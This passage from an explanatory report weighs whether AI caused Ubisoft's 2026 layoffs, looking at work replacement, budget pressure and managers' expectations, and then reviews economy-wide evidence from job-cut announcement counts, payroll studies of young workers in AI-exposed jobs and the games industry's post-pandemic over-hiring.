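The claim that AI caused a job cut can mean several things. AI may have taken over the employee's work, spending on AI may have left less money for other staff, or managers may have cut jobs because they expected AI to save labour later. Each explanation needs different evidence. Ubisoft's spending on Teammates, for example, is much better evidence about the budget than about who does the work.

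#### AI did the work

The only labour-saving tools Ubisoft described in any detail were the quality-control bots. None of the reports on the June cuts mentions testers as a target, though a studio like Belgrade may well have employed some.

AI is a more plausible cause of the cuts in San Francisco, which included marketers and engineers, according to Game World Observer. By mid-2026, AI tools could write advertising copy, produce images and handle a good deal of routine programming. Winnipeg's engine programmers also did work that AI could help with. AI could therefore have done some of these employees' tasks, but there is no report that Ubisoft gave those tasks to an AI tool. Its plan to move marketing into the Creative Houses explains at least part of the San Francisco cuts.

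The pattern of cuts is also a little odd if AI was replacing workers. A company that automates testing or marketing would probably trim those jobs at many sites and keep some people to supervise the tools. Ubisoft instead closed two studios, regardless of whether the people there were artists, programmers or managers.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because AI might save a little labour everywhere. If AI tools had made everyone only about 2% more productive, Ubisoft could have closed two support studios, divided their work among the other studios and saved rent as well, so the list of affected sites doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

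However, a company in that position should be able to make about as many games as before with fewer people, and Ubisoft was cancelling and delaying games. The larger release schedule from April 2027 barely affects this argument, since big games take years to make and the schedule probably includes several that Ubisoft had delayed. In May, the company said that AI applications "can help", which sounds like an early stage, and it didn't claim to have measured any productivity gain.

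AI may have made some of the lost jobs easier to do without, but there is no good evidence that it had replaced the people who held them.

#### AI took the budget

On 10 June 2024, exactly two years before the cuts, Guillemot had already told the news agency AFP that generative AI's capital costs were a serious hurdle, according to a photo caption in PC Gamer's story on the closures.

Spending on Teammates probably counts as part of Ubisoft's fixed cost base, because that includes cash spending on research and development. If so, for each extra €1 million a year it spends on AI, Ubisoft has to save €1 million elsewhere to reach its target. At the costs assumed above, that amount would pay for 10 to 17 jobs.

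Ubisoft's investment in research and development fell 12% in the year to March 2026, from €1,235.6 million to €1,084.2 million. If spending on Teammates rose that year, spending on other projects must have fallen by more than the €151.4 million drop in the total.

This is the most believable way for AI to have contributed, but nobody outside Ubisoft can say how much it did. The company has not published what it spends on Teammates, and Gamereactor reported that Motherbrain's budget and headcount were also undisclosed. AI spending would have to have risen by about €23 million to €38 million a year to match the full savings from the June cuts, which is a lot for an experimental game.

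If Ubisoft had cancelled Teammates in January, it would still have had falling sales, seven cancelled games and most of the €185 million left to save. It would very likely have made cuts of about the same size, although perhaps a few dozen jobs would have survived.

#### Managers expected AI to save labour later

Managers can cut jobs because of AI before they have a working tool, as long as they believe one is coming. Ubisoft's managers plainly expected a lot from AI, and the company told investors in May that it was confident of staying "at the forefront of this transformation". A manager with that belief might close a support studio during a quiet year, expecting to need fewer people when work picks up again.

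Nothing Ubisoft has published shows that its managers reasoned this way. In May, it said it would reach its cost target through careful hiring and "targeted restructurings", and that it might also sell assets. It did not mention savings from AI. The savings programme had already reduced fixed costs by nearly €325 million before the June cuts, so Ubisoft didn't need a new theory about AI to keep cutting costs.

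Ubisoft's silence is weak evidence, however. Investors often like to hear that AI will reduce costs, but many players and developers dislike generative AI, so a games company has reasons both to mention it and to keep quiet. An expectation that AI will reduce costs could also have affected which studio Ubisoft closed without affecting how much it wanted to save. For example, it might have made managers more willing to give up Winnipeg's engine programmers than a team of artists. That is only a guess, but a public explanation about costs would leave out this sort of influence.

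### How the coverage brought in AI

IBTimes UK began its story on the embargo by claiming that layoffs were accelerating around the world as AI "increasingly replaces jobs across industries, including the gaming sector". In the next paragraph, it attributed the Ubisoft job losses to "ongoing organisational restructuring". It gave no evidence that AI had replaced jobs at Ubisoft and did not mention AI again.

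PC Gamer was more careful. It accurately reported that Ubisoft was investing heavily in generative AI "at the same time" as it was cutting jobs, but did not say that one had caused the other. Readers may still infer a connection.

The November cuts in Montreal and Quebec City were easier to attribute to AI because Ubisoft announced them on the same day as Motherbrain. MobileSyrup joked in the subheading of *Ubisoft unveils new GenAI subsidiary after laying off nearly 200 Canadians* (2026) that "AI slop" would now help make games in place of the laid-off workers. The joke misdescribes Motherbrain, whose announced purpose is to put AI characters into games, not to take over the work of making them, though it works as a comment on the company's priorities. GamesRadar+ wrote in its headline that Ubisoft "dumps its money" into AI, though the company had not disclosed the amount. Gamereactor stated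 that Ubisoft did not link the two announcements.

Ubisoft did not blame AI for the June cuts; that explanation came from outside the company. In November, Ubisoft cited changing production needs, as Gematsu reported. The June cuts therefore don't fit the term "AI washing", which some critics of AI stories use for job cuts that a company makes for other reasons but attributes to AI.

The evidence is against the idea that Ubisoft cut jobs because of AI and used its finances as cover. Its financial problems were in its published accounts, and it had announced the savings target and the studio closures months earlier. It also discussed AI freely in its investor announcements, so it wasn't hiding its interest in the technology.

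### Records that would settle it

Six days after Ubisoft's announcement, the French studio Quantic Dream announced 115 job cuts, more than a quarter of its staff in France. Eurofound's official entry attributes them to the commercial failure of the game Spellcasters Chronicles and a "strategic shift toward AI-generated content". According to the union STJV, which was in a bitter dispute with Quantic Dream at the time, the company said that subcontractors or "generative AI" could replace the lost jobs. The failed game may well have mattered more than AI, but these accounts are evidence about the company's own plans. No comparable statement has emerged from Ubisoft.

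The closest evidence of a link to AI is Eurofound's entry on the voluntary departures that Ubisoft proposed in Paris in January, which describes a restructuring "amid rapidly accelerating technological changes". This is weak evidence, because the phrase doesn't mention AI and describes the setting more than the cause. The entry also gives 200 positions as roughly 5% of 1,100 employees, when the correct figure is 18%, so its exact wording may be unreliable too.

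Several internal records would be much more useful:

- The business case that managers approved for the June cuts, especially any assumption that AI would let Ubisoft make a game with fewer people.
- The plans for handing over work from Winnipeg, Belgrade and San Francisco. They would show whether other employees, outside contractors or AI tools took it on, or whether the work simply ended.
- The budgets for Teammates before and after January, with a note of where any extra money came from.
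- Figures for how much time AI tools were saving, if Ubisoft collected them before it chose which jobs to cut.

A mention of AI in one of these papers would not be enough by itself to show that AI caused the cuts, because a business case can include a possible gain that nobody relied on. The evidence would be stronger if the number of jobs changed when managers changed their assumptions about AI.

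The best chance of seeing such a record is in Barcelona, where Ubisoft had to give the workers' representatives written reasons for the 51 proposed dismissals. Neither side appears to have published the reasons.

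## How far AI explains job cuts across the economy in 2026

IBTimes UK placed the Ubisoft layoffs in a worldwide wave of jobs lost to AI, and recent headlines seemed to support this. HR Dive had reported, probably less than a week before Ubisoft's announcement, that American employers blamed AI for 38,579 of the job cuts they announced in May. That was the largest monthly number since counting began in 2023, and it made up 40% of the month's cuts, up from 7% in January.

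One view of such figures is that AI is already replacing many workers. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, comes close to this view. His American firm helps laid-off people find work and publishes the job-cut count that headlines cite. In its June *Challenger Report* (2026), he called AI "the dominant force" in the technology industry's cuts. The best evidence for this view is what employers themselves say, along with payroll records that show young people losing ground in jobs that AI can partly do.

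The other view is that most cuts credited to AI have other causes. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, takes a similar view. She said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that there is a story that AI is replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The best evidence for her view is how few Americans are being laid off. First-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in a week in late November, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

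Magrini and Challenger disagree less than their positions suggest. Magrini denies only that AI is replacing workers en masse, and Challenger told Marketplace that November's announcements were "not anything super-alarming". The harder disagreement is about how far to trust an employer's explanation for job cuts, which depends on how the cuts are counted.

### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

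Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. It draws on mass layoff data that state labour departments collect, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). The firm sorts the cuts by the reason given in the employer's announcement, such as AI, market and economic conditions, closing, restructuring or loss of contract, but does not investigate whether that reason is true.

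Announced cuts also do not always lead to dismissals. Employers may be removing vacant posts or spreading the cuts over months, and some cuts never happen, as CME Group warns. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Challenger's latest release, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). A plan like that can enter the count in one month even though the jobs will disappear over four years.

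The table below shows the 2026 figures up to November. The totals come from the firm's own reports, and the AI figures for November and for the year come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news story about the latest report. The rows for January to April, July, and August to October are differences between published running totals, so later revisions could make them slightly wrong.

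| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026, up from roughly 5%, or 54,836 cuts, in all of 2025.

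AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) shows total cuts down 41% on the first 11 months of 2025, a year inflated by 293,753 cuts that the firm attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, the same number of AI-linked cuts would have been 12% of the total, still more than double the 2025 share.

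The monthly swings are harder to explain if the count tracks what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for fewer than 9,000 cuts in the three months from August to October, then for nearly 21,000 in November alone. The count changed because different large companies happened to make announcements, not because the tools got worse and then recovered. Fortune (2025) had already described the firm's figures as volatile, and the AI category varies more because it is smaller than the total.

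In November, for example, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger said companies in these two industries, not only technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Together the two industries announced slightly more cuts than employers in all industries attributed to AI that month, so a few announcements could account for most of the AI total.

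Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in 11 months, fewer than the 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in that one exceptionally quiet week. The comparison is rough, because Thanksgiving held claims down and most layoffs are too small to be announced. But the cuts blamed on AI also come to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Even if AI caused all of them, layoffs on this scale would barely move the unemployment rate.

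Very few of Ubisoft's June job cuts can be in these figures. At most 110 were in the United States, and the company's stated reasons would have put them in the categories of restructuring, closing or economic conditions.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

Employers have an obvious motive for AI washing. "We are automating" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "our sales fell", and nobody asks for proof. Kiernan Green suggested a sensible test in the Human Resources Director article. He wrote that an AI plan looks a lot like plain cost cutting if it doesn't specify the work it changes.

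Many announcements are probably too vague to pass that test. Challenger told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI, so anyone counting AI job cuts has to decide whether an allusion is enough. Procter & Gamble's cuts are also in product supply, meaning factories and warehouses, where companies were automating long before generative AI. If a company cites "AI and automation" together, some of the jobs attributed to AI may be lost to conveyor systems and conventional robots.

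The AI heading covers several causes, even when the employer is sincere. In June, Challenger described technology companies as "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' May report, he had spoken of companies restructuring "as they reposition for an AI-driven economy". A company may cut a job because software now does it, because the money for the salary went to a data centre, or because of what a manager expects to happen in the future. These causes were also distinct in the Ubisoft case, and only the first is replacement in the sense most readers will have in mind.

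Some job cuts have more than one cause. Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (November 2025) quoted Challenger as saying that some industries were "correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic" at the same time as AI was arriving. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 and bought AI coding tools in 2025 could truthfully give either reason for layoffs, though investors would prefer to hear that AI was the cause.

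None of this establishes how common AI washing is. Showing it in a particular case would require evidence that the company would have cut the same jobs without AI, which outsiders rarely get.

The count can also be too low, because some employers have good reasons to keep quiet about AI, such as customers who dislike it or a union that would demand to negotiate over it. Games publishers have both. A company that closes an office because software now does the office's work can truthfully announce just an office closure, and the cuts will probably be counted under "closing".

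The count has a larger gap because companies can shrink without laying anyone off. If 10% of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces half of them, it has 50 fewer jobs and no layoffs to announce. An employer that expects AI to take over junior work might well do this, since it avoids severance pay and headlines. The low number of benefit claims doesn't rule this out, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. So a count of layoff announcements could exaggerate AI's part in layoffs and still miss most of its effect on employment.

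That is why the studies of payrolls matter more than the monthly headlines. They don't depend on what an employer chooses to say.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The best-known of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and then tracks employment by age.

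The paper finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since the paper's first version in August 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

Both sides quote this paper a little carelessly. The 19% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how much young employment in exposed jobs fell. If young employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that it fell by about 11% in exposed jobs. If it grew by 23% in less exposed jobs, the same gap would mean almost no fall. The finding of "no widespread displacement" describes the whole economy, so it doesn't rule out harm to smaller groups, such as 22-year-old programmers looking for a first job.

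The main objection is that the economists know which occupations AI could affect, but not which employers have handed work to it. Anything else that hurt junior office jobs after 2022 would produce a similar gap, and obvious candidates include higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same gap in public data. They used two American sources. One is the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which report employment and hiring by industry and state, and the other is the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that records people's occupations. In each they calculated

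R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

where each term is the number of people employed in that group. The first bracket is how young workers are distributed between exposed and other jobs, and the second is the same thing for older workers. If R falls, young workers have lost ground in exposed jobs compared with their elders. Subtracting the older group is useful because it removes changes that hit workers of all ages in exposed jobs equally.

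R fell by 0.178 (about 16%) in the industry data and by 0.127 (about 12%) in the household survey. These drops are fairly close to the Stanford result, although the age groups and periods differ.

In the industry data, young people's employment fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% elsewhere. In the household survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. They fell behind because employment grew for everyone else, including older people in the same occupations. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job was 72.3% in most of 2022 and 72.0% in the latest period, so whatever is happening in exposed jobs has not yet left many more young people out of work overall.

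Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for the years around two earlier recessions, using the same list of exposed industries. R fell by 0.168 after the 2001 recession and by 0.193 after the 2008–2009 recession. Generative AI played no part in either fall. Young people in these industries seem to fare worse whenever employers become cautious, so a gap of this size does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

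That is a strong point, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. In both earlier periods, employment in the exposed industries fell for older workers too. This time it did not, which a business cycle explanation has to account for. There was also no recession. Meng and Chen found that R nearly always stayed between −0.084 and 0.083 in ordinary periods between 2004 and 2019, so the recent fall is unusual for a growing economy.

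The public data also have weaknesses. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight in the household survey, the fall shrank from 0.127 to 0.020, which could easily be chance. The industry result held up under equal weighting, but it was not clearly different from the results of randomly reassigning exposure within broad sectors (p = 0.121). This suggests that part of the pattern may reflect changes across whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than AI exposure itself. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to generative AI.

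In the household survey, nearly all of the gap appeared between July 2025 and September 2026, when AI tools were becoming able to finish longer pieces of work without help. Up to June 2025, it was about 2% and indistinguishable from zero. This timing would fit an AI effect, but it fits less well with the Stanford account, in which the gap was already visible by the summer of 2025. However, the survey was too small to reliably detect a gap below about 11% in the earlier period, so it may have missed one.

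### Studies that know which employers use AI

An obvious improvement on measuring exposure to AI is to measure who actually uses it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark. For the 2025 version of their study, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at some 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than about 1%. Meng and Chen report that the 2026 version also found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that had adopted AI.

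This is the best evidence for the view that AI has changed little so far. The main objection is that the 2025 results covered only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when most people used chatbots to draft text or answer questions, and AI tools have improved greatly since. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss effects on both. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, an accountant may lose clients to a rival firm's software even though her own firm never bought any.

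Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger took a similar approach in the United States and got a different result. They identified companies that had adopted generative AI, largely from job advertisements for people to integrate it, and found that junior hiring slowed at those companies compared with others. But companies do not adopt AI at random, and the early adopters may have been technology firms that would have hired fewer juniors anyway. Meng and Chen cite other American research that links the adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

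The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The Danish study measures the effect of AI adoption at a workplace, while the Stanford study measures changes in an occupation, whatever their cause. Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones. An average across workers of all ages will hide a fall among the youngest, who are a small part of most workforces.

The studies have not settled whether young workers' jobs disappeared mainly because employers hired fewer people or because they let more go. Meng and Chen tried two standard ways of counting and got opposite answers. Most of the relative decline comes from people leaving if hiring includes everyone who starts a job, but from weaker hiring if it includes only those still there at the end of the quarter. The total decline is the same either way. The difference matters for the layoff debate because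 weaker hiring doesn't involve anyone losing a job.

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The government's jobs report for November showed a loss of 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment still fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). AI probably has made it harder for young people to get into some office jobs, although a hiring slump could explain a good part of that. Employers blame AI for a fifth of announced cuts, but the true share could be much lower and cannot currently be estimated reliably.

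### The games industry's own layoffs

Games studios were cutting jobs heavily before AI could do much of their work. Farhan Noor's widely used tracker recorded about 8,500 layoffs across the industry in 2022, 10,500 in 2023 and 14,600 in 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The AI tools of 2023 and 2024 could suggest lines of code and produce concept art, but they could not finish most of a programmer's or animator's weekly tasks, so they are unlikely to have caused the higher layoffs of those two years.

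Over-hiring explains more of the job cuts than AI does. People stuck at home in 2020 and 2021 bought and played more games, and publishers hired staff and bought studios as if this would last. Embracer, a Swedish group that had bought dozens of studios, began closing and selling them in 2023 after a partnership worth about $2 billion fell through. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, laid off about 830 people that September, and its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, told staff that the company had been spending far more than it earned.

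Budgets were rising at the same time. Britain's competition regulator reported in 2023 that big publishers were approving games with development budgets of $200 million or more, compared with $50 million to $150 million five years earlier. At that price a publisher can afford fewer projects, and one that sells badly can force a studio to close. Ubisoft's accounts also point to weak sales and high budgets.

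These causes are connected. A publisher that hired too many people in 2021 might have kept them if its games had sold, and a $200 million game is only a problem when players don't buy it. But all these causes were in place by 2023, and together they are enough to explain layoffs on this scale without AI.

Microsoft's Xbox division, which cut jobs again in July 2026, is a harder case to judge than most. A year earlier, Microsoft had cut about 9,000 jobs across the company, cancelled games including Perfect Dark and Everwild, and closed the studio making Perfect Dark. Phil Spencer, then head of gaming, told staff that the aim was to focus on "strategic growth areas" and remove layers of management. He didn't blame AI. But Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year that had just ended, so the rest of the company was competing with AI for money.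 Xbox's console sales were also falling, which would have made it a target for savings anyway. AI spending is a much more plausible contributor there than at Ubisoft, whose AI projects are tiny by comparison, though it would have contributed by reducing the money available for staff, not by automating their work.

The Game Developers Conference, the games industry's main professional gathering, surveys the industry's workers every year. In its 2025 survey, developers most often gave restructuring as the reason for layoffs (22%), followed by declining revenue (18%) and market shifts (15%), while 19% said they had been given no reason. "Restructuring" is a vague term that could cover some AI-related decisions.

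In the 2026 survey, 28% of about 2,300 respondents said they had been laid off in the previous two years. Among US respondents, the figure was 33%. Some 36% of all respondents used generative AI at work, mostly for tasks such as research, brainstorming, emails and help with code. Just over half thought the technology was bad for the industry, up from 30% a year before. Respondents volunteered, and people who had lost a job may have been more likely to take part, so the layoff figures could be too high.

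The survey does not connect developers' use of AI with job losses. A developer who uses an AI tool every day may lose her job for an unrelated reason, such as a cancelled game.

The argument that AI was not yet good enough to cause layoffs also gets weaker each year. It works for 2023, when the tools were poor, but by 2026 AI could do much of a studio's routine programming, and Quantic Dream's June cuts show that at least one studio planned to use AI. Over-hiring, expensive games and weak sales are still a better explanation than AI for most of the industry's layoffs since 2022. For the newest layoffs, it is worth asking each company what happened to the work its laid-off staff did.
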